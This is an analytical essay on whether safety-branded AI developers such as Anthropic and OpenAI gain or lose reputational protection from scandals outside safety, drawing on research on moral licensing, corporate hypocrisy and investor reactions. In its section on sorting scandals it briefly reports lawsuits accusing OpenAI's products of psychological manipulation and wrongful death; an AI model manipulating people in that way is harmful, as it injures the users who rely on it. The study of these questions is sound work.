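# Scandals outside the safety domain at AI developers that market themselves on safety

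## Which AI developers sell themselves on safety, and which scandals fall outside it?

The American AI developers Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have said publicly since their first years that advanced AI could do great harm and that they intend to develop it carefully. Both have also got into trouble over matters with no obvious link to that harm. Anthropic settled a lawsuit with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice that the actress Scarlett Johansson found strikingly like her own, and it had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

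Researchers who study corporate reputation say that how much a good name helps a company that misbehaves depends partly on the kind of misbehaviour. A company known for clean factories may get some leniency over a pay dispute but none over a chemical spill. This idea is hard to apply to AI developers because there is no agreement on what "safety" covers. A critic can treat a copyright suit against Anthropic as a copyright matter, or as a sign that the company's talk of responsibility is empty. The question is which view critics take, and why.

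### The companies with a safety brand

An AI developer uses safety branding when it publicly presents itself as more careful about the dangers of AI than its rivals, whether or not this is true.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that sells itself on safety. When its shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had had "an obsession with safety and public benefit" from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company has also published commitments and keeps a public account of how it is meeting them (Anthropic, 2025). Near the top of that account is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, which ties the precautions around a model to how dangerous the model could be.

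The same theme runs through Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone is weak evidence of branding, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum, which has no notable safety brand, has a 50,400-word risk section. Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring it political backlash and unusually heavy regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in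 *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That warning is better evidence, because it implies that Anthropic thinks the public has noticed its positions.

Even writers who doubt that Anthropic's safety brand is sincere, or that it can last, agree that the brand exists. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, says the company has tried since its founding to pass for the responsible alternative to OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls it the industry's "self-appointed safety leader". Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, has some sympathy for cynics who see the company's warnings as scare-mongering for marketing. None of these accounts is friendly, which makes them better evidence of the brand than a testimonial would be.

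In June 2026, the Financial Times compared how often Anthropic and OpenAI used terms related to risk, regulation and safety, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. The newspaper counted these terms in the public communications of each company and its chief executive since the start of the year, which for Anthropic meant official statements, social media posts and contributed articles. Anthropic and Amodei used them about 5 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 times for OpenAI and Altman. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times, "vulnerability" 128 times and "safeguard" 121 times, while OpenAI used them 30, 10 and 33 times.

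Changing the word list would not close a gap this large. But a word count measures how often a company talks about danger, which is not quite the same as claiming to be careful. Anthropic spent part of the spring discussing Mythos, a model it presented as unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and "vulnerability" is the standard term for such a flaw. "Safeguard" comes closest to a claim about the company's own conduct, and OpenAI looks less silent on that word. It wrote "safeguard" slightly more often than "risk", while Anthropic wrote "risk" nearly three times as often as "safeguard". The count also covers less than half of one year and excludes 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI went through the board crisis, the voice dispute and the row over exit agreements.

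For those years, OpenAI's promises are the better evidence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It declared that its main fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A nonprofit controlled the company, and in OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman presented that structure as a precaution because it would let the company cancel its obligations to shareholders "if needed for safety".

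OpenAI has since become less vocal about safety. Ebrahim, a professor of management, noticed in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing, released in November 2025, no longer included the word "safely". In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the filings year by year and showed that the statement had shrunk from several sentences to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that without an explicit mention of safety, it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for it.

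He may be right about the boards, but the deletion is weaker evidence about the brand than it seems. OpenAI's 2018 charter stated the mission in nearly the same sentence, also without "safely". The real change is that the newer statement of principles has fewer safety commitments than the charter had around that sentence. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists five principles, which are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety has no heading of its own, and the pledge to stop competing with a rival and assist it does not appear. Altman does write that OpenAI must make safe systems and keep working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He also calls the company's early worry about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, misplaced. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* compares the two documents and also finds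 the emphasis moving towards social and economic questions.

OpenAI's safety brand was strong when its best-known scandals outside safety broke, but it has since weakened. Its conduct in 2023 and 2024 is therefore a better test case than its conduct in 2026.

Safe Superintelligence Inc., co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also markets itself on safety. It calls safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" and says its business model protects it from short-term commercial pressure. The company plans a single product and has little else in public view. It seems to have given critics hardly anything outside safety to object to, so the cases worth studying come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

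### Two predictions about a copyright scandal

The research relevant to these cases developed around corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning company actions that benefit society or stakeholders beyond what the law requires. Stakeholders are people with something to gain or lose from the company's conduct, such as employees, customers and neighbours. Safety research that is not legally required fits this definition, but a safety brand as a whole fits it less well, because part of the brand is promises about future conduct and part of it helps to sell the product. A domain is the subject area of a good or bad act, such as the environment, the treatment of employees or AI safety.

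The insurance effect is the milder reaction to misconduct that a company earns through earlier good conduct. *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (Godfrey, 2005) argues that good works build goodwill, or "moral capital", which protects a company's relationships when it later does harm. This goodwill works like character evidence at a trial. People judging whether the company acted with a guilty mind give it the benefit of the doubt and want a lighter punishment. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies and found such an effect for some kinds of CSR.

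A good reputation can also make a scandal worse. The hypocrisy penalty is the harsher reaction a company faces for misconduct because it claimed to be better. For AI developers, the form to watch is conversion, in which a critic uses misconduct outside safety as evidence that a developer's safety branding is hollow. For example, a novelist engages in conversion by writing that Anthropic stole books and so cannot be trusted with a dangerous technology, but not by writing only that it stole books. The linking argument is the critic's reason, stated or not, for treating the misconduct as evidence about safety.

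According to the domain-match hypothesis, a good reputation protects a company when its misconduct is in a different domain, but protects it less, or backfires, when the misconduct is in the same one. If that holds for AI developers, a copyright scandal should lead few commentators to call the company's safety claims false. They would argue about fair use, the size of the payment and what authors deserve, and some might go easier on the company because they think well of its safety work. They should judge a broken promise about testing a dangerous model much more harshly, because the company would have failed at what it advertised.

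The rival prediction assumes that people take "we are careful about AI" to mean "we are the sort of people you can trust". Misconduct of any kind would then be evidence against the claim, and a copyright scandal should readily produce conversions. Godfrey leans toward this view. He expected people to weigh a company's moral record as a whole, across many kinds of activity, and warned that when a company does good works but also commits glaring violations, people may come to see the good works as hypocritical.

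Godfrey's reasoning makes it hard to expect both that people will confine blame to the domain where a scandal occurs and that a safety reputation will help a company in a copyright case. Such a reputation can soften people's judgment of book piracy only if they think it reveals something about the company's general character. If they do, they have no obvious reason not to treat piracy as evidence of character too. The domain-match hypothesis can still hold, but only if people let a company's safety work improve their view of its copyright conduct and are reluctant to let piracy worsen their view of its safety work.

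Conversions can be found by reading what critics wrote, but finding softening requires comparing a safety-branded developer with an unbranded one that did much the same thing. If nobody mentions safety after a copyright scandal, people may have been lenient, or they may just have been thinking about copyright.

### Sorting the scandals

Anyone testing these predictions has to decide which scandals fall outside safety before looking at how critics reacted. Otherwise a defender of the domain-match hypothesis could relabel every scandal that critics tied to safety as a safety scandal, which would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove.

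A workable rule is that conduct falls inside the safety domain if it made a model more dangerous, exposed people to the danger, or broke a promise about how the company would handle it. Conduct falls outside if it would be just as wrong at a company that had never built an AI model and has no bearing on what the models can do to people.

Under this rule, the safety domain includes harm done by models, such as the harm alleged in the lawsuits Ebrahim mentions, in which plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's products of psychological manipulation and wrongful death. It also includes release decisions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, which it described as too dangerous for the public, and about two months later it released Fable, a version with added guardrails. Whether those guardrails were good enough is a safety question. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also a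 safety matter, since it began when the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Broken or diluted safety pledges count as well, and Stan lists one that Anthropic weakened in the first half of 2026.

An attack on a developer's safety brand does not always draw on a scandal outside safety. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, which is a criticism about safety.

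Copyright and voice likeness fall outside the safety domain because companies that don't develop AI can commit the same wrongs. Downloading pirated books would be as wrong for a publisher as for an AI developer, and an advertising agency can imitate an actress's voice without owning an AI model. The companies arguably claim more than safety in this narrow sense. Amodei put "public benefit" beside safety at the stock exchange, and Tangermann takes Anthropic's brand to be that of an ethical company, which taking authors' books without paying would breach. This objection has force and may well explain some conversions, but the narrower claim is a better starting point because a domain as wide as ethics would include all misconduct and leave nothing to compare.

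Exit agreements and governance are borderline cases. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company. Banks and film studios use these agreements too, which is a reason to treat them as an employment matter. But at an AI developer, the employees bound by them may be the ones who know most about the risks.

Governance scandals are harder still to classify, partly because the companies themselves have classified governance in different ways. OpenAI's charter lists its promise to limit conflicts of interest under broadly distributed benefits rather than long-term safety, which favours treating a boardroom fight as a separate subject. Yet Altman tied the company's legal structure directly to safety in a 2023 essay, and Anthropic has done something similar with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board and is meant to protect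 its public mission. Tangermann writes that the Trust can formally delay or stop a model's release, though a former employee told *The Verge* that it had no meaningful power. If the Trust does have that power, a dispute over who controls it could decide whether a dangerous model is released, so conversions over governance and exit agreements are weaker evidence against the domain-match hypothesis than conversions over books or a voice.

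## What has research found about misconduct inside and outside a company's area of good works?

Some of the most direct evidence for the domain-match hypothesis concerns people rather than companies. *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) reports a pilot and two further studies on when someone's good deeds make observers more willing to excuse that person's later bad behaviour, which psychologists call moral licensing. In the pilot, participants were more forgiving of wrongdoers who had done good beforehand.

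In the next study, participants excused blatant transgressions, meaning acts that are clearly wrong, only when the person's good deeds were in a different domain. They were somewhat lenient toward a sexual harasser who had fought drug use among adolescents, but not toward one who had fought sexual harassment, because that person's behavior looked hypocritical.

In their last study, Effron and Monin found the same result for blatant acts and also tested ambiguous ones, such as behaviour that might or might not be sexual harassment. Good deeds in either domain made participants more lenient about the ambiguous acts, but only good deeds in the same domain as the act did so by changing what participants thought had happened. If a man known for campaigning against harassment makes an awkward remark to a colleague, people may decide he was just clumsy. If he is known instead for volunteering with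 teenagers, they have no particular reason to reinterpret the remark, though they may still go easier on him.

*Moral self-licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes two ways that people who have done good may give themselves permission to misbehave. Good deeds can build up moral credits, which offset bad deeds, or they can serve as moral credentials, which are evidence of good character that people use to interpret an unclear act. An observer can reason in the same two ways about someone else's misconduct. In Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, Effron compared credits to a bank account and said that a bad deed offset by credits needs no innocent explanation. Credentials help only if there is some doubt about what happened or why.

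These results support the domain-match hypothesis for blatant misconduct but not for ambiguous misconduct, where a good record in the same domain helped. A developer with a safety brand might therefore get the benefit of the doubt over a debatable decision to release a model, but not over a plainly broken promise to test it. Outside the safety domain, the developer would probably get some leniency even for blatant misconduct. This last prediction assumes that people judge a company much as they judge a person, and that they see the misconduct as being in a separate domain.

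### Companies that fail at what they are known for

The first assumption seems to hold reasonably well. In *Does the perception of incongruence hurt more?*, Gistri, Corciolani and Pace (2019) described an invented smartphone maker to 129 undergraduates. Some students read that people admired the company for its environmental record, and others read that people admired it as an employer. After a distracting task, each student read a newspaper article accusing the company of either dumping polluting waste in illegal landfills or exploiting its workers.

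Students judged the company more harshly when the scandal was in the area it was known for. On a nine-point scale of attitudes to the company, the green company scored 3.26 after the pollution story and 4.16 after the story about workers. The good employer scored 3.36 after the story about workers and 4.35 after the pollution story. Willingness to buy followed the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, it was 2.92 for the green company after the pollution story and 4.00 after the story about workers.

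The design rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that students minded one scandal more than the other. Each scandal matched one reputation but not the other, and the two did about equal damage when averaged over both reputations. The same illegal landfill hurt the company with a green reputation more than the one known as a good employer.

Gistri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 120 students and a company known only for its environmental policy. Attitudes averaged 3.36 after a scandal that matched this reputation and 4.62 after one that didn't. The matching scandal also made students more uncomfortable, but discomfort accounted for only about a seventh of its effect on attitudes, and the rest is unexplained. In a further study, when the scandal matched the reputation, an apology limited the damage from discomfort better than a payment did, although students in a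 preliminary test had rated the two responses as about equally fair. Apologizing may therefore help a company that has contradicted its own brand more than paying its victims would.

*Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* (Chen, Hang and colleagues, 2020) used larger and older samples and asked directly about hypocrisy, with statements such as that the company "pretends to be something that it is not". Agreeing with that statement is close to conversion, because the participant has treated misconduct as evidence against the company's good image. The other experiments mostly measured how much people liked or trusted the company, and someone can dislike a company without thinking it a fraud.

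In their third study, participants read about a fictional retailer that closed an unprofitable shop and partly blamed the cost of training young workers. The retailer helped most of its middle and senior staff find jobs in its other shops but did nothing for the young workers, and local youth unemployment rose to more than double the national average. Some participants had already learned that the retailer worked to reduce rural youth unemployment, and others that it worked to protect birds. A control group had learned nothing about its good works.

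The retailer's record also varied in strength. With a strong record, the company gave £2 million every year whatever its profits, donated 80% more than the industry average and let employees spend 240,000 paid hours helping charities. With a weak record, it gave only 30% of the industry average and in some years gave nothing.

Of the 515 British participants, 325 passed the attention checks. On a seven-point scale, perceived hypocrisy averaged 3.75 for the company with the strong record, 4.42 for the one with the weak record and 4.50 for the one with no known record. The strong record reduced perceived hypocrisy whether or not the misconduct was in the same domain as the good works, but Chen and colleagues found a larger reduction when the domains differed (F = 4.24, p < .05). This supports only the part of the domain-match hypothesis that predicts weaker protection when the domains match.

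The size of the gap in this study is uncertain. In the manuscript's breakdown of results by domain, the averages for the two weak-record groups are identical to figures from an earlier check on whether participants had understood the materials, which looks like a copying error.

The fourth study is a better guide to the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues replaced the stories about good works with environmental scorecards, in case the tone of the stories had influenced people. The retailer with the strong record ranked second out of 56, and the one with the weak record ranked 26th. In the scenario, the retailer then opened a shop that either led to a 55% fall in the local bird population or took away a popular gathering place, leaving 55% of residents feeling they had lost a strong sense of community. Among the 576 Americans who passed the attention checks, perceived hypocrisy on an eleven-point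 scale averaged 5.57 for the strong record, 7.49 for the weak one and 7.65 for no record.

In the statistical model, a better record lowered perceived hypocrisy by .39 standardised units when the misconduct was in another domain and by .30 when it was in the same one. About three-quarters of the effect thus remained when the misconduct directly contradicted the company's reputation. The difference between the two figures fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p < .06). This suggests that domain does not decide whether people call a company a hypocrite.

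Both studies also suggest that a weak record of good works gives a company little protection. The company with a mediocre record did about as badly as the one with none. The retailer earned its protection through sustained and costly giving, so a developer whose safety brand consists mostly of statements may not get the same benefit.

Chen and colleagues trace the protection to warmth, an impression of kindness and generosity. A strong record made the retailer seem warmer, which made its motives seem more genuine, which in turn made it seem less hypocritical. In the studies that also tested competence, it did not explain why people thought the motives genuine. A safety brand could make a developer seem technically serious but not warm, and would then protect it less than charitable giving protected the retailer.

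### What investors did

Research on share prices has an advantage over these experiments, because investors can lose money if they misjudge a company. Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and Corporate Social Responsibility Aberrations, Trends, and Hypocrisy*, studied the option backdating scandal in the United States. Companies had recorded share options as if granted on an earlier date, when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable to the executives who received them. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, investors tended to punish a company more harshly when its good works and misconduct were in the same domain.

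Backdating is a failure of corporate governance, so the corresponding reputation is for good governance. The study is therefore especially relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both presented their unusual legal structures as a reason to trust them. But it covers only one type of scandal, and companies do not acquire reputations at random. Investors may watch a company known for good governance more closely, or may have paid more for its shares because of that reputation. Either would make its share price fall further, even if no one felt deceived.

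Lenz, Wetzel and Hammerschmidt (2017), in *Can doing good lead to doing poorly?*, studied the wider question of how good works affect a company's market value when the company also behaves irresponsibly.

Market evidence that good works help a company less after misconduct does not show whether they still offer some protection or do harm. Suppose good works add 10 points to the value of a company that has done nothing wrong. If misconduct reduces that benefit to 4 points, the company is still better off for its good works. If misconduct turns the benefit into a loss of 4 points, the company would have done better without them. The harsher punishment that Janney and Gove found is consistent with either case.

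Another reason for caution is that studies in which reputation made no difference are probably underrepresented in the published literature. In a meta-analysis of research on CSR and company performance, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) found that statistically significant results, whether positive or negative, were more likely to be published.

### Can a good record do net harm?

The experiments and market studies generally show that a good record protects a company less when the misconduct is in the same domain, at least when the misconduct is clear. Their results differ on whether the company ends up worse off than if it had never done the good works. Testing that requires a comparison company with no good record, which Gistri and colleagues did not have. Both of their companies were well regarded, so the students' harsher judgment of the polluter with a green reputation does not show that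 a company with no environmental reputation would have been judged less harshly.

In *CSR in times of crisis*, Koch, Viererbl and colleagues (2024) compared misconduct inside and outside a company's area of good works. Participants read an article about a company's commitment to healthcare, one about its commitment to fighting sexism, or nothing about its social commitments. All of them then read a newspaper article in which the chief executive faced allegations of sexism. The healthcare work softened the damage to the company's reputation, but the work against sexism led to more negative perceptions of the company.

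This result is the strongest support for the full domain-match hypothesis, since the company's good works protected it in one condition and backfired in the other, even though the scandal was the same. It is also an extreme case. The chief executive was personally accused of what the company had campaigned against, and few corporate scandals contradict a company's good works so directly.

*Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance* (Hickman and Wong-On-Wing, 2024) used an experiment to compare how investors react to failures at a company focused on CSR and at a traditional one. Investors reacted more mildly to an ordinary business failure at the CSR company, and its better reputation explained the difference. This protection did not extend to failures directly related to the company's social or environmental impact. Hickman and Wong-On-Wing had predicted that investors would punish the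 CSR company more than the traditional one for such a failure. The result was in that direction but was not statistically significant, so it could reflect a small real effect or chance.

In both of the studies that varied the domain, Chen and colleagues found that a strong record made the retailer seem less hypocritical, even when its misconduct was in the same domain. They also describe earlier experiments with different results. Shim and Yang (2016) found that a history of good works had no effect on perceived hypocrisy. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that a company seemed more hypocritical if its good works came before the misconduct than if they came afterwards as a response. This is a different comparison because it involves a company that starts doing good after a scandal, rather than one that never does any.

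The findings probably disagree partly because the teams measured different things. Koch and colleagues asked about reputation, Hickman and Wong-On-Wing studied investors' reactions, and Chen and colleagues asked about hypocrisy. A good record could make a company seem more sincere and also lower its overall standing, because people had expected more of it.

The scandals also differed in how ambiguous they were. A retailer that builds on wetlands may have misjudged the effect on birds, and participants who knew of its conservation work could reasonably think so. This would fit Effron and Monin's finding that moral credentials work within a domain when an act is ambiguous. But ambiguity does not explain every result. Koch and colleagues told participants only of allegations against the chief executive, which also leaves some doubt, and the company's work against sexism still backfired.

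On this evidence, a company's good works probably protect it less when the misconduct is in the same area, and they may do net harm. An AI developer loses little by having a safety brand if the brand merely stops helping during a safety scandal, but if the brand makes the damage worse, every public promise about safety adds to what the developer stands to lose.

### A second scandal

Most of the experiments gave participants one scandal to judge, but OpenAI had a board crisis and disputes over a voice and over exit agreements within about seven months. Shiu and Yang (2016), in *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?*, examined what happens to the insurance effect when a company gets repeated bad news.

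They searched the *Wall Street Journal* for reports about 399 large American companies between 2000 and 2008, using 18 keywords such as "fraud", "pollution", "lawsuits" and "product safety". After they removed events that came too close to other news, 1,384 remained. For each event, they added up the share's abnormal returns from three days before the report to three days after it. An abnormal return is the part of a share price movement that the share's usual behaviour does not explain.

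To measure good works, Shiu and Yang took scores from KLD, an agency that rated companies on matters such as community relations, the environment and the treatment of employees. They divided each company's score by the average for its industry and multiplied by 100. Their measure of a company's long-term record was then

L = ½A₁ + ¼A₂ + ⅛A₃

where A₁ is the adjusted score one year before the event, A₂ the score two years before and A₃ the score three years before. Recent good works therefore counted for more than older ones.

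Companies with better long-term records of good works lost less of their share value when bad news broke. Good works in the current year made no significant difference. Shiu and Yang take this to mean shareholders doubt the motives behind recent good works and trust a long commitment. OpenAI published its charter more than five years before the board crisis of November 2023, so its safety reputation at least had time to form.

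The benefit faded after a company's first negative event. At the first event, the coefficient linking the company's long-term record to its abnormal returns over the whole period was 0.0077 (standard error 0.0035), which is statistically significant. At the second event it fell to 0.0058 (standard error 0.0042) and was no longer significant. The estimates for the third and later events were lower still, and none was significant. Shiu and Yang describe a "credibility cliff" and advise managers that they can probably appeal to their good works only once.

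The figures fit a gradual loss of protection about as well as a sudden one. The estimate for the second event is still three-quarters the size of the first, and the difference between them is smaller than either standard error. An estimate can lose significance because the effect has gone or because the data have become too noisy to show it. The estimate for returns on the day of the event fell more steeply, from 0.0022 to 0.0009, which suggests that some of the protection had gone. Good works explained very little of how share prices moved, even at the first event, and Shiu and Yang say that their results are not evidence of cause and effect.

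They did not sort the events by domain either, so a company's second piece of bad news might have repeated the first or been unrelated to it. If scandals in different domains use up the same stock of goodwill, OpenAI's dispute over a voice could have left it with less protection in a later dispute over employee contracts, which would not have happened if each domain has its own stock. The credits explanation seems to favour a single stock, since a bank account does not usually record what each withdrawal was for, but that is an inference from a metaphor.

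### Misconduct that is common, or that hurts outsiders

Backdating involved many American companies, and many AI developers without a safety brand have also faced copyright complaints. When misconduct is common in an industry, people may learn little from it about any one company. They may blame the whole industry or decide that such conduct is normal there. A copyright scandal would then hurt a safety-branded developer less than if that developer alone had copied books.

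There is also an argument for the opposite result. When many companies claim to be responsible, outsiders struggle to tell sincere efforts from superficial ones, and a scandal at one company can cast doubt on the rest. People also expect more from a company with a strong record, so they may react more sharply when it turns out to resemble its rivals. This worry applies especially to companies that market themselves on safety, because a company that claimed to be different cannot easily defend its misconduct by saying that others did the same.

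Chen and colleagues told participants how the retailer's good works compared with its industry's, but not whether other retailers had caused similar harm, so their results cannot show which of these reactions is more likely.

Who the victims are could matter too. Exploited workers have a contract with the company, whereas people living near an illegal landfill never agreed to anything. In the experiment by Gistri and colleagues, students reacted about equally badly to the two scandals on average, and their verdict changed with whether the scandal matched the company's reputation. This is a rough test of whether the victims' identity matters, because pollution and exploitation also differ in many other ways.

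There is better evidence that the protection depends on who benefits from the good works. Shiu and Yang report that Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen found an insurance effect for CSR aimed at society as a whole or at people outside a company's direct business dealings, but not for CSR aimed at its trading partners. Generosity to a supplier can look like ordinary commerce. Research to prevent AI disasters is supposed to benefit everyone, so it belongs with the kind of CSR that gave protection. Safety work that mainly reassures business customers would be closer to CSR aimed at trading partners.

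### From fictional retailers to AI developers

The experiments by Gistri and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used only invented companies, which kept participants' earlier opinions from affecting the comparison. But participants also formed and revised their view of the company in a single sitting. People who write about Anthropic or OpenAI have often followed the company for years. They may have decided long ago whether its safety claims are sincere, and a new scandal may only give them an occasion to say so.

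Chen and colleagues also had participants answer questions on a scale and showed them the word "hypocritically". A journalist covering a copyright case would have to think of the developer's safety brand unprompted before accusing it of hypocrisy. The ratings may therefore overstate how often critics would make the connection. They also could fail to reflect how much damage one persuasive critic can do.

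Chen and colleagues used only scandals of moderate severity, and they warn that more serious ones may produce different reactions. They also tested only environmental and community matters, and only in Britain and the United States. Gistri and colleagues relied on students with an average age of 21. The market studies avoid some of these problems, but they cover publicly traded companies. Anthropic was still privately held when it settled with authors, so the settlement could not affect a public share price.

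A more basic difficulty is that the researchers decided where each domain began and ended. Chen and colleagues could safely treat protecting birds and training young shop workers as separate domains, because few people would connect them. Hickman and Wong-On-Wing instead separated ordinary business failures from failures related to a company's social or environmental impact. These two approaches give different results for a company that is known for its environmental work and then mistreats its employees. Under Chen and colleagues' approach, the misconduct is in a different domain and the company keeps most of its protection, but under Hickman and Wong-On-Wing's, it is a CSR-related failure and the company loses that protection.

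Book piracy by an AI developer raises the same problem. Most of these studies would predict some leniency if people read a safety brand narrowly. If people read it broadly, the developer can expect weaker protection at best, and no experiment with retailers can settle which reading people adopt.

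## Is a safety claim about one kind of risk or about a company's character?

What the domain-match hypothesis predicts about a copyright scandal depends on whether a safety brand is a narrow claim about dangerous models or a broad one about responsible conduct. A developer's critics and defenders are likely to disagree about which it is.

*From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) discusses a similar dispute about William Bennett, a former US education secretary and drug czar. Bennett edited *The Book of Virtues* and had a reputation as a national scold, but he gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His detractors said he had preached virtue while practising vice, and his defenders replied that he had never spoken out against gambling. Effron and colleagues suggest that the two camps described the same facts at different levels of abstraction. To his supporters,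 Bennett had fought illegal drugs and then enjoyed a legal pastime. The more abstractly people describe a promise, the more kinds of conduct can break it. Amodei's talk of "safety and public benefit" encourages people to describe his promise abstractly, while a policy that ties precautions to a model's abilities encourages a concrete description.

How people describe a safety claim may depend on whom they want to win. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024) describes three experiments on this. People who want to attack an opponent look for comparisons that expose an inconsistency, and people who want to defend an ally insist that the situations are too different to compare. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that a charge of hypocrisy usually helps the accuser dismiss an unwelcome message. A commentator who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated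 would benefit from showing that the people who warn about them are frauds. That motive is a reason to check the basis for the charge, though it doesn't make the charge false.

In two studies with 962 participants, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* found that people blamed someone more for harming the environment if that person had spoken up for climate protection. The extra blame was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy. If the same holds for AI, people who worry most about AI risk would probably be the least likely to treat a copyright scandal as proof that a company's safety claims are empty.

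### Two theories of hypocrisy

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, proposes a false-signalling theory: people resent hypocrites because someone who condemns a wrong misleads others into believing that he doesn't commit it himself. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the paper's five studies. In one, participants thought worse of a person who illegally downloaded music if he had condemned downloading than if he had only lied about doing it. In another, they judged people who condemned a wrong but admitted committing it no more harshly than people who committed it and kept quiet. Admitting to a different wrong of similar gravity did not soften their judgment.

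Condemning a wrong also improved a person's reputation more than directly claiming to be innocent of it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing it wasn't taking safety seriously enough, and that criticism may have helped Anthropic's brand more than any statement about its own care.

A developer might be careful with its models but careless with copyright. If people resent hypocrites for sending false signals, its safety brand should cause it little trouble, because what it led people to believe about its models is true. It would look hypocritical only if it had also condemned piracy, or if people had taken its safety claims as a sign of general good conduct. By the same theory, Anthropic's warning to investors in its prospectus that AI could be catastrophic may have softened later criticism of its safety record, but it should not help the company in a copyright case.

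Effron and colleagues offer a broader theory, in which a hypocrite is someone who claims a moral benefit without deserving it. Such benefits include other people's trust, the right to judge others, and feeling virtuous. A person can obtain them by sending a false signal, but he can also feel more virtuous than he should without misleading anyone.

O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, ran seven experiments with 3,468 participants to distinguish between the two theories. The experiments described people who worked in harmful industries and did good in secret, so that nobody else could be misled. In one experiment, a man worked for a company that promoted either tobacco or fast food, and he privately volunteered against either tobacco addiction or obesity. Participants thought he was more likely to be acting out of guilt, and rated him more hypocritical, when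 he fought the harm his own employer caused than when he fought the other harm (3.86 versus 3.30 for hypocrisy on a seven-point scale). Across the experiments that made this kind of comparison, the gap averaged 0.44 standard deviations, a modest effect.

The last experiment is more relevant to AI developers because the good deed had nothing to do with the harm. The head of a company that sold addictive opioids gave money anonymously to an art museum. Participants rated his hypocrisy at 5.33 if the gift relieved his guilt about the opioids, 4.48 if he still felt guilty, and 4.76 if they learned nothing about his feelings. A good deed in another domain can therefore look hypocritical if the person seems to forgive himself too easily.

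On this theory, a developer could be entirely sincere about safety and still look hypocritical over copyright if it seemed to expect authors' trust because of its safety work, or to feel less bad about taking their books because it believed it was protecting humanity. A critic who says this is attacking the company's self-regard. This is not strictly a conversion, since the critic may accept that the safety work is real.

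The tobacco results also suggest that if a company pirated books, its grant to struggling writers would look more hypocritical than its safety research. But O'Connor and colleagues studied individuals who hid their good deeds, whereas a safety brand is public and helps sell a product. People may be quicker to suspect a company of claiming credit it hasn't earned.

### Four linking arguments

Both theories explain why people react this way, but whether misconduct outside safety is evidence about safety depends on the argument a critic uses to connect the two. There are four such arguments, about character, honesty, oversight and the scope of the word "safety".

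People who make the character argument treat misconduct as a sample of how a company behaves. A developer that takes books without paying has put its own advantage ahead of other people's rights, so it might do the same when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. Effron and colleagues note that people readily think of organisations as if they were individuals, which helps explain the argument's appeal. But the employees who collect training data may never meet those who test models. The inference is much stronger if the same executives make the decisions in both areas, or if the pressure to keep up with rivals that led to the piracy also affects safety testing.

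Some of the argument's appeal may also be cultural. In one study that Effron and colleagues review, an employee promised to deliver data by a certain date and then failed to. American participants lowered their opinion of his integrity more than Indian and Taiwanese participants did. One possible reason is that Americans more readily see a single act as a sign of a lasting trait, although they may also have taken his reluctant promise more literally. In another study, participants in the United States, Japan and Indonesia condemned an employee's misdeed, such as reckless driving, more harshly if he had preached against that same misdeed, but not if he had preached against an unrelated one. People who dislike a company's copyright conduct may still think badly of its character, but these results give little reason to expect them to judge it more harshly because it preached about safety.

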